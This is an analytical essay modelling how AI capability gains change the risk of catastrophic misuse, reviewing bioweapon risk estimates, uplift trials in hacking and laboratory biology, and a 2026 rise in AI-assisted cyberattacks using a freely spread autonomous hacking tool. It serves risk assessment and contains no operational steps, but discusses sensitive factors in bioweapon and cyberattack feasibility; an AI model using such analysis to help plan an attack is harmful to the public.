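Risk also accumulates when AI stops improving. If ten able people each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over ten years. A developer that stops releasing stronger open-weight models keeps the yearly chance from rising, but the people enabled by earlier models can keep trying.

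### The first attacker and the crowd

If every able attacker were certain to succeed, the catastrophe would happen as soon as the would-be attacker with the lowest of the *N* thresholds became able. If thresholds follow a bell curve, we could draw many groups of *N* thresholds from it and record the lowest in each group.

| Would-be attackers in each group | Average position of the lowest threshold, in standard deviations below the population's average | Standard deviation of the lowest threshold, as a multiple of the population's |
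|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.30 |

The lowest threshold varies less as the group grows, because a bell curve thins out faster further from the average. A group of 1,000 almost always includes somebody with a threshold well below the average, but rarely anybody with one much more than four standard deviations below it.

Differences between attackers therefore smooth the rise in the number of able attackers more than they smooth the arrival of the first one. For example, 1,000 would-be attackers might have thresholds with a standard deviation of five capability increments.

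| Quantity | Models needed for it to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Share of people able to attack | 13 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year, if each able person has a 1% chance | 8 |
| Chance that at least one person is able | 4 |

The middle row is the most relevant to a real catastrophe. When able attackers usually fail, the chance of catastrophe rises more smoothly, because several people must become able before a success is likely. It still goes from low to high over eight models, compared with 13 for the headcount, so the rise is faster than the gradual view suggests, though it isn't a jump.

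Even when the range is narrow, the first attacker's arrival is hard to predict because it depends on the average threshold, the spread and the number of willing people, all of which are uncertain. If there were ten times as many willing people as estimated, the first able person would arrive about three models earlier than expected, even if the other two estimates were correct.

The narrowing also depends on the bell curve's thin tail. Suppose instead that the expected number of able people doubles with each model in the early stages, however far back one looks. This is an exponential tail, and a power law of skill produces one if each model lowers the required skill by the same proportion. The chance that at least one person is able then rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about four and a half models, whether there are 1,000 would-be attackers or a million. A larger population makes the first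 able attacker likely to appear earlier but doesn't shorten this range. Under the bell curve, increasing the population from 1,000 to a million shortens it from about four and a half models to three.

### Strong attackers and numerous ones

A catastrophe could come from one of a few highly capable organisations or from one of many weak individuals. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to estimate which is more likely in biology. In the model, an actor who intends harm must pass a series of independent steps to cause a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-curve. Power is assumed to follow a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

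The main finding was that if an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps required falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

As a toy case, suppose 10,000 weak actors have a 10 per cent chance of passing each step, 100 middling actors have a 50 per cent chance, and one strong actor has a 90 per cent chance. Each actor tries once.

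| Steps | Expected successes, weak | Expected successes, middling | Expected successes, strong | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.81 | Almost 100% |

A successful attack most likely comes from the strong actor if it takes ten steps, from the middling group if it takes six, and from the weak group if it takes two. A group's size raises its expected number of successes only once, but a low success rate per step lowers that number at every step, so a long chain stops almost all weak actors.

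Each step that AI takes over shortens the chain, multiplying the weak group's expected successes by ten, the middling group's by two and the strong actor's by only about 1.1. The total therefore grows slowly at first and then quickly. Going from ten steps to nine raises expected successes by about 30 per cent, whereas going from three to two raises them more than fivefold. Someone who saw little change as AI took over the first few steps would underestimate the effect of the later ones.

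The toy case treats everyone in a group as identical, so it exaggerates how thoroughly a long chain of steps eliminates weak actors. In practice, people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. If 100 of the 10,000 weak actors were as able as the middling ones, the group's expected successes at ten steps would be about 0.1 instead of one in a million. Grouping people under a broad label such as "novice" can therefore hide the more able members, who matter most when one success is enough.

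Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. Suppose an actor succeeds at each of nine steps 90 per cent of the time, but at the tenth step only once in 1,000 attempts. If AI made the nine easier steps certain, the actor's overall chance of success would increase about 2.6 times, whereas raising only the hardest step's success rate to 10 per cent would multiply it by 100.

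### Whether one step stops nearly everyone

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in developing a biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe is so hard that it rules out weak actors altogether. Such an agent has to spread by itself, he argues, and it has to be new, because health authorities already know how to respond to a familiar disease. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, so nobody can calculate it from the design. A developer would have to test and modify it repeatedly, at great expense and with a growing risk of discovery.

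Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks better AI wouldn't remove the obstacle, because attackers would lack real-world data, not intelligence. He concludes that individuals and very small groups can't develop such an agent. States mostly have easier ways to make war, so the remaining candidates are well-resourced ideological organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

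Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says held that weak actors together pose most of the danger. His account seems to reverse their main finding. In their abstract, they name highly powered actors as the likely perpetrators, with weak actors more likely only when few steps remain. His emphasis on a single dominant step is also close to their result about the hardest step, but he adds a claim about which step is hardest and how much harder it is than the others.

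The claim is plausible for entirely new organisms, but Montague supports it with reasoning rather than measurements. It also doesn't cover an attacker who uses a known virus that has already spread in nature. Montague accepts that this is possible, and that smallpox in particular could return only through synthesis, but expects existing vaccines and experience to make an outbreak manageable. An outbreak that the world eventually contained could still kill tens of thousands of people. His argument therefore gives much stronger reason to doubt that a lone attacker could cause a global catastrophe than to doubt that one could cause a serious epidemic.

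### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

Righetti estimates the risk of that lesser catastrophe. He considers individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who make a known virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He starts with the number of people who have the necessary money, then multiplies it by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. He then multiplies the resulting probability by the number of deaths to get the expected harm.

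Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI has crossed two thresholds. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti doesn't report that any system has crossed these thresholds. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that risk has jumped or that it would.

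The table gives his central estimates for three groups, sorted by education. The rows for able people and expected releases multiply those estimates together.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
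| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| **Able people, today** | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| **Able people, with AI** | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try each year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| **Expected releases per 1,000 years, today** | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
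| **Expected releases per 1,000 years, with AI** | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

In his summary, Righetti labels the row on practical obstacles as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but in his detailed estimates he treats it as a success rate. Only a success rate fits his results. If 65 per cent of able biologists and 26 per cent of the others were caught or stopped, the model would give more than 230,000 able people today, far above his total.

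In simulations that allow for uncertainty in every factor, that total is 89,000 people today and 981,000 in the scenario. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20 per cent. The yearly probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

The number of able people grows 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold, because the people AI enables are less likely to attack than those who were able already. Biologists with PhDs are about a fifth of the able people today but account for three quarters of expected releases, since Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. AI only doubles the number of able biologists, and nearly all the newly able people come from the two larger groups, where people are much less likely to try.

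The growth in risk also depends on willingness. Without Righetti's assumption that people in the two larger groups become twice as likely to try, expected releases would rise only 4.4-fold. In other simulations, he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, and expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000.

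The size of the increase depends heavily on whether biologists are more willing than other graduates. Four of the reviewers who checked Righetti's model suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, and two argued the opposite. If biologists were only as willing as other graduates are today, the yearly probability of an epidemic would start at about 0.05 per cent and rise to 0.9 per cent, a 19-fold increase. The final risk would be almost the same, but the rise would be far steeper because experts would pose less risk at the start.

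In the scenario, graduates replace biologists as the most likely attackers and account for about 60 per cent of expected releases. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift when an attack becomes easier.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Eleven reviewers, six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records, made their own estimates with the same model. Their final answers did not have to match its results. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

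| | Able people, today | Able people, with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| All reviewers, median | – | – | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Specialists only, median | 75,000 (20,000 to 238,000) | 350,000 (50,000 to 850,000) | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

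The specialists expected smaller increases in both measures, but they also thought the number of able people would grow faster (nearly fivefold) than the risk (threefold). This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

Some of the uncertainty is shared by all attackers. Righetti's 20 per cent chance that a release becomes an epidemic rests partly on a 40 per cent chance that at least one known virus design would work. If none would, every attacker using a known design would fail, so on his figure the chance of an epidemic from a known design could not exceed 40 per cent, however many people tried. The at-least-one formula assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, so it would overstate the risk for large numbers of attackers.

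Risk can also rise without any new attackers, and a count of able attackers would miss that increase. In a further scenario, AI helps people find a virus that specialists think could spread about as widely as COVID-19. The number of able people stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are deadlier.

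### Low probabilities and quiet years

Although one success would be a catastrophe, the risk in Righetti's estimate rises almost in proportion to the expected number of successes. At an expected 0.01 epidemics a year, the formula gives a 0.995 per cent chance of at least one. The two figures nearly match because two epidemics in the same year are very unlikely. If ten successive models each enabled another 1 per cent of graduates, and nothing else changed, each model would add about the same risk.

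Even if one success is enough, that doesn't by itself make the risk curve steep. It makes each additional attacker matter more, but it changes the curve's shape only when the expected number of successes approaches one. In Righetti's scenario, the expected number is only about 0.01 a year, but over 20 years the chance of an epidemic would be about 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at today's rate.

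Because these yearly probabilities are so low, the absence of attacks is almost useless as evidence of how high the risk is. At today's estimated risk, the chance of going ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 98.5 per cent. At seven times that risk, it is still 90 per cent. A government that waited for a disaster to learn whether the risk was at the higher level would usually wait for decades.

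Failed attempts are more frequent than successful ones and could give earlier warning. If Righetti's rates of willingness also apply to people who would fail, two or three people a year start serious work on such a weapon today, and about five would in his scenario. Even a complete count of attempts would understate the growth in risk, because attempts would only double while the risk rose sevenfold. How far the attempts got would be a clearer sign. About one in 340 would end in the release of a virus today, compared with about one in 90 in the scenario.

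## Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts

In Righetti's scenario, AI multiplies the share of people who could make a virus by 11 among science and engineering graduates, but by only two among laboratory biologists. If AI does help weaker attackers this much more, their personal thresholds move closer to those of experts, and many people become able to attack over the span of a few models. If AI helps everyone equally, or favours experts, the thresholds stay spread out.

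A novice with a skill of 2 and an expert with a skill of 8 might both attempt an attack of difficulty 10. The gap between their thresholds depends on how much a unit of AI capability adds to what each of them can do.

| Added by each unit of AI capability | Expert's threshold | Novice's threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Two for the novice, one for the expert | 2 | 4 | 2 |
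| One for the novice, two for the expert | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Experiments can't measure these thresholds directly, so they compare success rates with and without AI. Task difficulty affects which group seems to gain more. In the next example, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four.

| Task | Novice, without AI and with it | Expert, without AI and with it |
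|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20%, 50% | 90%, 97% |
| Hard | 0.1%, 0.4% | 20%, 50% |

With the same help, the novice gains more percentage points than the expert on the easy task but fewer on the hard one. Measured as a ratio, the novice's gain is larger on both tasks. If novices gained the most percentage points in a trial, the reason may only be that the task was easy.

### Estimates for amateurs, gangs and states

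Murray and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks cover every level of the OC scale, from amateur phishing at OC1 to state espionage at OC5. Each model calculates expected damage from a set of factors. Human experts, or language models simulating them, judged how much each factor would change from its level without AI if AI could complete a given hacking task and all easier ones. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws.

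Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. Amateur phishing gained most from the models of autumn 2025, because the simulated experts thought these models were already good at researching victims and writing personal messages. Estimated damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, so they left out some of the rare, very costly attacks that raise the average.

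The lack of a pattern is weak evidence that AI helps all levels equally. Each level had its own type of attack, so comparing amateurs with spies also means comparing phishing with espionage. The phishing result is especially uncertain because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

Human experts estimated AI's effect only for ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. Their combined estimate of total risk rose with every harder task that AI could do. The simulated experts' estimate sometimes fell, even though they had been told that the AI could still do all the easier tasks. The simulated experts also gave estimates up to 70 per cent lower than the humans' for quantities such as the number of attackers. Some of the humans' answers were odd too. One expert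 gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI, and another gave the same figure for every task.

All of these results are judgements, not observations of attackers. The human judgements cover only one level of attacker, so the comparison between levels depends entirely on the simulated experts.

### Hackers with and without help

Trials provide better evidence, though they use exercises instead of real attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight hacking tasks designed to be within a novice's reach. Over 101 attempts, participants with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A separate task-by-task analysis also found an advantage for the group with AI-written code, but it was not statistically significant.

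Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this may be luck, since people who rank low on a few attempts have often been unlucky and tend to do better next time anyway. The study included no experts, but novices are probably the largest group of would-be attackers. If the effect is real, bringing their thresholds closer together could steepen the curve a great deal, even if experts remained far ahead.

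*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial that separated participants by skill. RAND ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

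These differences are consistent with AI narrowing the gap, but most were too small to be statistically significant. If the trial had four equal groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), each contained about 39 people. At mid-range success rates, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many participants.

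Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. The AI of the time was not enough for most people in either skill group, and the trial does not show which group was closer to succeeding. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. AI may therefore have helped novices start attacks more than it helped them finish.

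*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the hacking-training company Hack The Box, covers a wider range of skill. It compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest in November 2025. The table shows how the AI teams' advantage changed towards the top of the rankings.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams' | Speed of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams' |
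|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams solve them faster. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that less experienced teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower on average.

The advantage in solve rate shrinks partly because no team can solve more than 100 per cent of the challenges. If human teams already solve 60 per cent, AI teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and the company ranked them by their contest results, so a high rank could reflect good use of AI as well as prior skill. If the top 5 per cent was counted separately for each kind of team, it included only about six AI teams.

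The gain in speed matters for total risk even if it enables no new attackers. An expert who goes from 10 attacks a year to 41 adds as many attacks as 31 novices who each go from none to one. AI could thus enable more novices to attack and still widen the gap between the damage a novice does and the damage an expert does.

### When the AI does the hacking

By spring 2026, AI had made the difference in skill between the two groups in RAND's trial almost irrelevant to the trial's challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a program in which an AI model writes and runs software by itself, solved each challenge in under an hour. These included challenges that nearly everyone had failed to solve in eight hours with the chatbots of 2025. The computing cost less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained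 no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person only had to step in occasionally when a process got stuck.

In these exercises, AI replaced skill, as expected from the argument for a steep rise. Neither novices nor technical users had come close to completing the harder attacks, but less than a year later anyone who could install the program could probably complete them. A trial of the 2025 models would have given little warning of this change.

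However, RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, so they did not test whether novices could. Nobody was watching the target systems for intruders or responding to them, either. Against an active defender, an expert may still know when to stop, hide or change the plan, while a novice might not recognise the danger. For this reason, Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

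Money can also take the place of skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps. Letting a model process ten times as much text while it worked improved its performance by up to 59 per cent and required no technical sophistication from the operator. Differences in budget could therefore keep the thresholds of people who use such agents spread out.

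### Biology at the computer and in the laboratory

In biology, AI has helped novices much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Access to AI models raised overall accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent.

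On three of the four tests with results for experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, while experts scored 31 per cent. Experts still scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 33 per cent against 25 per cent for novices with AI.

These results don't show that the gap disappears when both groups have AI, because the experts didn't have it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. An early OpenAI trial gave GPT-4 to both groups and tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning a biological threat. Compared with using only the internet, GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The gains were not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that AI helps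 less skilled people most.

The novices also often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, almost twice the novices' score with AI. The novices could have matched it by copying its answers, so AI had not fully replaced skill. Zhang and colleagues found that 83 per cent tried to check the models' answers, and that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Novices may therefore gain from better models only if they also learn when to trust them.

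Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

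The trial also tested whether AI helped some novices more than others at growing cells, and found no clear differences by biology experience or reasoning ability. Each standard step up in reasoning test score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 without AI and by 1.84 with it. Only the effect without AI was statistically significant, but the two estimates are so similar that AI appears to have left the spread among novices roughly unchanged. However, the test could easily have missed a real difference, because almost all the participants had very little experience.

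Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would have got more from the same models, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. In one task, the models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Novices with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than novices without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. It is plausible that a trained biologist might have noticed the errors, but this is untested because the trial included no experts.

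AI can also let experts do work that novices would not attempt. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents give more people access to biological design tools and let expert users test far more designs. If so, the novice's threshold for a known attack and the expert's threshold for a new one could fall at the same time. A single measure of the gap between novices and experts would miss one of these changes.

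### Weaker workers and better judges

The idea that AI narrows skill gaps comes largely from studies of ordinary work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes evidence that AI helped less experienced and lower-performing workers most. Later research is more mixed. Some studies found that experienced people gained more, and one found that professional open-source programmers worked about 20 per cent slower with AI while believing they were 20 per cent faster.

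Differences in the time available may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues cite work suggesting that AI narrows differences in skill when time is short but benefits experts more when time is unlimited. If so, AI would narrow the gap more in quick, opportunistic crimes than in projects lasting months, and short trials would exaggerate how much it helps novices catch up.

Ma and colleagues' own experiment shows how novices can appear to catch up with experts when they have not. They gave 20 professionals half an hour and the same AI agent to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same information it then used to make predictions, so the predictions looked almost perfectly accurate but were meaningless. Eleven of the 20 finished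 analyses contained this error.

People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the results, and so finished less. Counting only completed work would therefore have underestimated the value of expertise.

How much this matters for an attacker depends on how quickly mistakes become obvious, and they usually become obvious faster in hacking than in a laboratory. This difference could explain why AI agents can make up for a lack of skill in hacking exercises sooner than AI advisers can in the laboratory.

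Workplace studies are also an imperfect parallel because they mostly measure how quickly or how well people do jobs they can already do. Employers have usually screened out anyone who can't do the work. Evidence that AI helps call-centre workers handle more customers therefore doesn't establish whether it would help a would-be attacker succeed for the first time.

Using AI may also leave a novice's own skill unchanged. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on six years of hacking competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University and warns that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. In 2026 the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes. Like script kiddies, people who rely on AI in this way are limited by their tool's weaknesses, whereas experts could look for a way round a new defence.

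### How close the failures were

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure uplift in studies of human users. Most trials report an average for each group, but even a precise average uplift would leave the shape of the risk curve uncertain, because the shape depends on the whole range of people in the group.

If five novices in 100 succeed without AI and 15 succeed with it, AI may have enabled ten people who were already close to succeeding, while the other 85 remain far from it. Or it may have brought nearly everyone close to success, with luck deciding who succeeded. A slightly better model would help few more people succeed in the first case, but most of the group in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by having everyone repeat the task. Mostly the same people would succeed again in the first case, while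 many of the successes would come from different people in the second.

It also helps to record how far each person gets before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of their laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. AI had apparently moved many novices closer to success without getting more of them through the whole sequence. If the same obstacles stop most of these novices, a model that helps people past those obstacles could enable many of them at once, even though the trial's main result showed no benefit from AI.

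## Whether attackers act independently, and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Having many would-be attackers makes the number who succeed predictable only if they act independently. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a working method of attack next year. If they search separately, about 1,000 will find one, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 60. If they are all waiting for the same free tool, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody publishes it, the expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

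The argument for a gradual rise therefore depends on attackers acting independently. This is probably the least realistic of the five premises, since criminals publish code, sell one another tools and copy what works.

### How one success can lead to others

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. Each person will join once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, even though a survey would have found the two crowds practically identical.

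Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, and just above 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100. The wider spread causes the jump by giving a few more people very low thresholds, and those people start the chain. A wider bell curve has the opposite effect among attackers who act independently.

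His thresholds concern willingness, and people are more willing to riot when many others are rioting because each is less likely to be arrested. Similarly, in cybercrime, each additional attacker may make the others slightly less likely to be caught when investigators are busy. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports that by November the firms that investigate breaches were working at capacity worldwide and some were turning cases away.

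Attackers can also make one another more able. Let *x* be the share of would-be attackers who are able to attack, and let *k* be the help that each would get if everybody else were able, measured in units of AI capability. If *k* is 10 and a fifth of the population is able, everyone has help worth two units on top of the AI itself. The able share must then satisfy

*x* = *F*(*c* + *kx*),

because the number of able people determines the help, and the help determines the number of able people.

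For example, suppose *k* is 10 capability increments and 5 per cent of people have thresholds in each increment just above the present level. A new model that is one increment more capable directly enables 5 per cent of people. Their help is worth half an increment to everyone else, which enables another 2.5 per cent. Help from that group enables another 1.25 per cent, and so on, to a total of 10 per cent. If each increment contains 10 per cent of people instead, every round is as large as the one before, and the process stops only where thresholds become sparser.

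A jump is therefore possible once *k* times the highest density of thresholds exceeds 1. For a bell curve, this density is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so *k* must be above about 2.5 standard deviations. The next table uses a standard deviation of five increments, wide enough to keep the rise fairly smooth if attackers were independent.

| Help if everyone were able (*k*), in increments | Largest share one model can enable |
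|---|---|
| −10 | 4% |
| 0 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 15 | 81% |

In the bottom row, even a tiny improvement in AI can take the able share from 27 to 90 per cent. The top row has a negative *k*, which means successful attacks make things harder for other attackers, for instance by prompting companies to fix the weakness involved. Dependence between attackers can therefore make the curve flatter or steeper.

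There seems to be no published estimate of *k* for any kind of attack. In a population this varied, a jump would require help equal to more than 12.5 increments, or over three years of progress if a new model arrives every three months. Exchanging tips is unlikely to help that much. If the standard deviation were only one increment, 2.5 increments of help would be enough, and a good manual might provide that.

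The equation gives the share at which the population settles, but not how long that takes. People need time to hear about a method and learn it, so a jump plotted against capability may look like a smooth rise over time.

### Copying and shared tools

In this equation, help grows with the number of able attackers. A published tool is different because a single author can help everyone at once. Like a new open-weight model, it causes a common shift, which lowers every threshold by the same amount, *u*. The able share then becomes *F*(*c* + *u*), with no chain reaction.

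A tool worth three capability increments has the same effect as three models released together. If the standard deviation is again five increments, the tool enables at most 24 per cent of the population.

Attacks that spread by copying should start in a few places and grow faster as more people are able to teach others, whereas a common shift should lead unconnected groups to start at about the same time. Police can slow copying by closing the forums where it happens, but they can do little about a common shift once many people have the tool behind it.

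The spread of ARTEX shows some of both. ARTEX is a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out hacking tasks, built for companies that want to test their own defences. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), it came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Each user has to run a web console, which researchers can recognise from outside. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count of every publicly exposed console between 1 June and 24 November. In August, fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. After the developer withdrew the program on 8 October, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week.

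The number of consoles grew slowly at first, even though the program was available in July, which suggests that people first had to hear about it and see that it worked. Word of mouth alone would normally make the weekly number climb as users multiplied, but after the withdrawal it stayed within a fairly narrow range. Publicity could explain this better, since press coverage and official warnings reach many unconnected people at once. The figures fit a common shift in July that took effect over several months as the news spread.

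The program kept spreading after it was withdrawn. Someone posted an English translation the same day, and by 24 November users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made more than 6,900 copies. Some people also changed the program before passing it on. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 operators' copies and found that they came from 11 modified versions.

However, the number of consoles is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and security testers, and a console that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than about eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the last week. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports 1,465 exposed hosts from a separate search in early November. Growth during the month and a difference in method may each explain part of the gap between these two figures.

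Weak attackers can also help strong ones. Novices used the program Cairn to "fetch credit cards", and Sanabria passes on a warning that more capable criminals could take over the copies novices leave unprotected, or steal what the novices have already stolen.

### The rise in reported attacks

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but gave no figure. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is mainly advice on defence. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, relays the agency's explanation that free attack programs had become widely available and attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately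 and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly totals in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short paper on leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of leaks through unauthorised access | Reports per day |
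|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Until September, the number of reports never rose by more than 29 per cent from one month to the next. In the first half of October, the daily rate was five times September's. Reports were already more frequent in the spring than in the year before. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for fiscal year 2025, or about 105 a month.

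The regulator's table does not record how many of the intruders used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but investigators would have to establish the method in each case to give an exact share.

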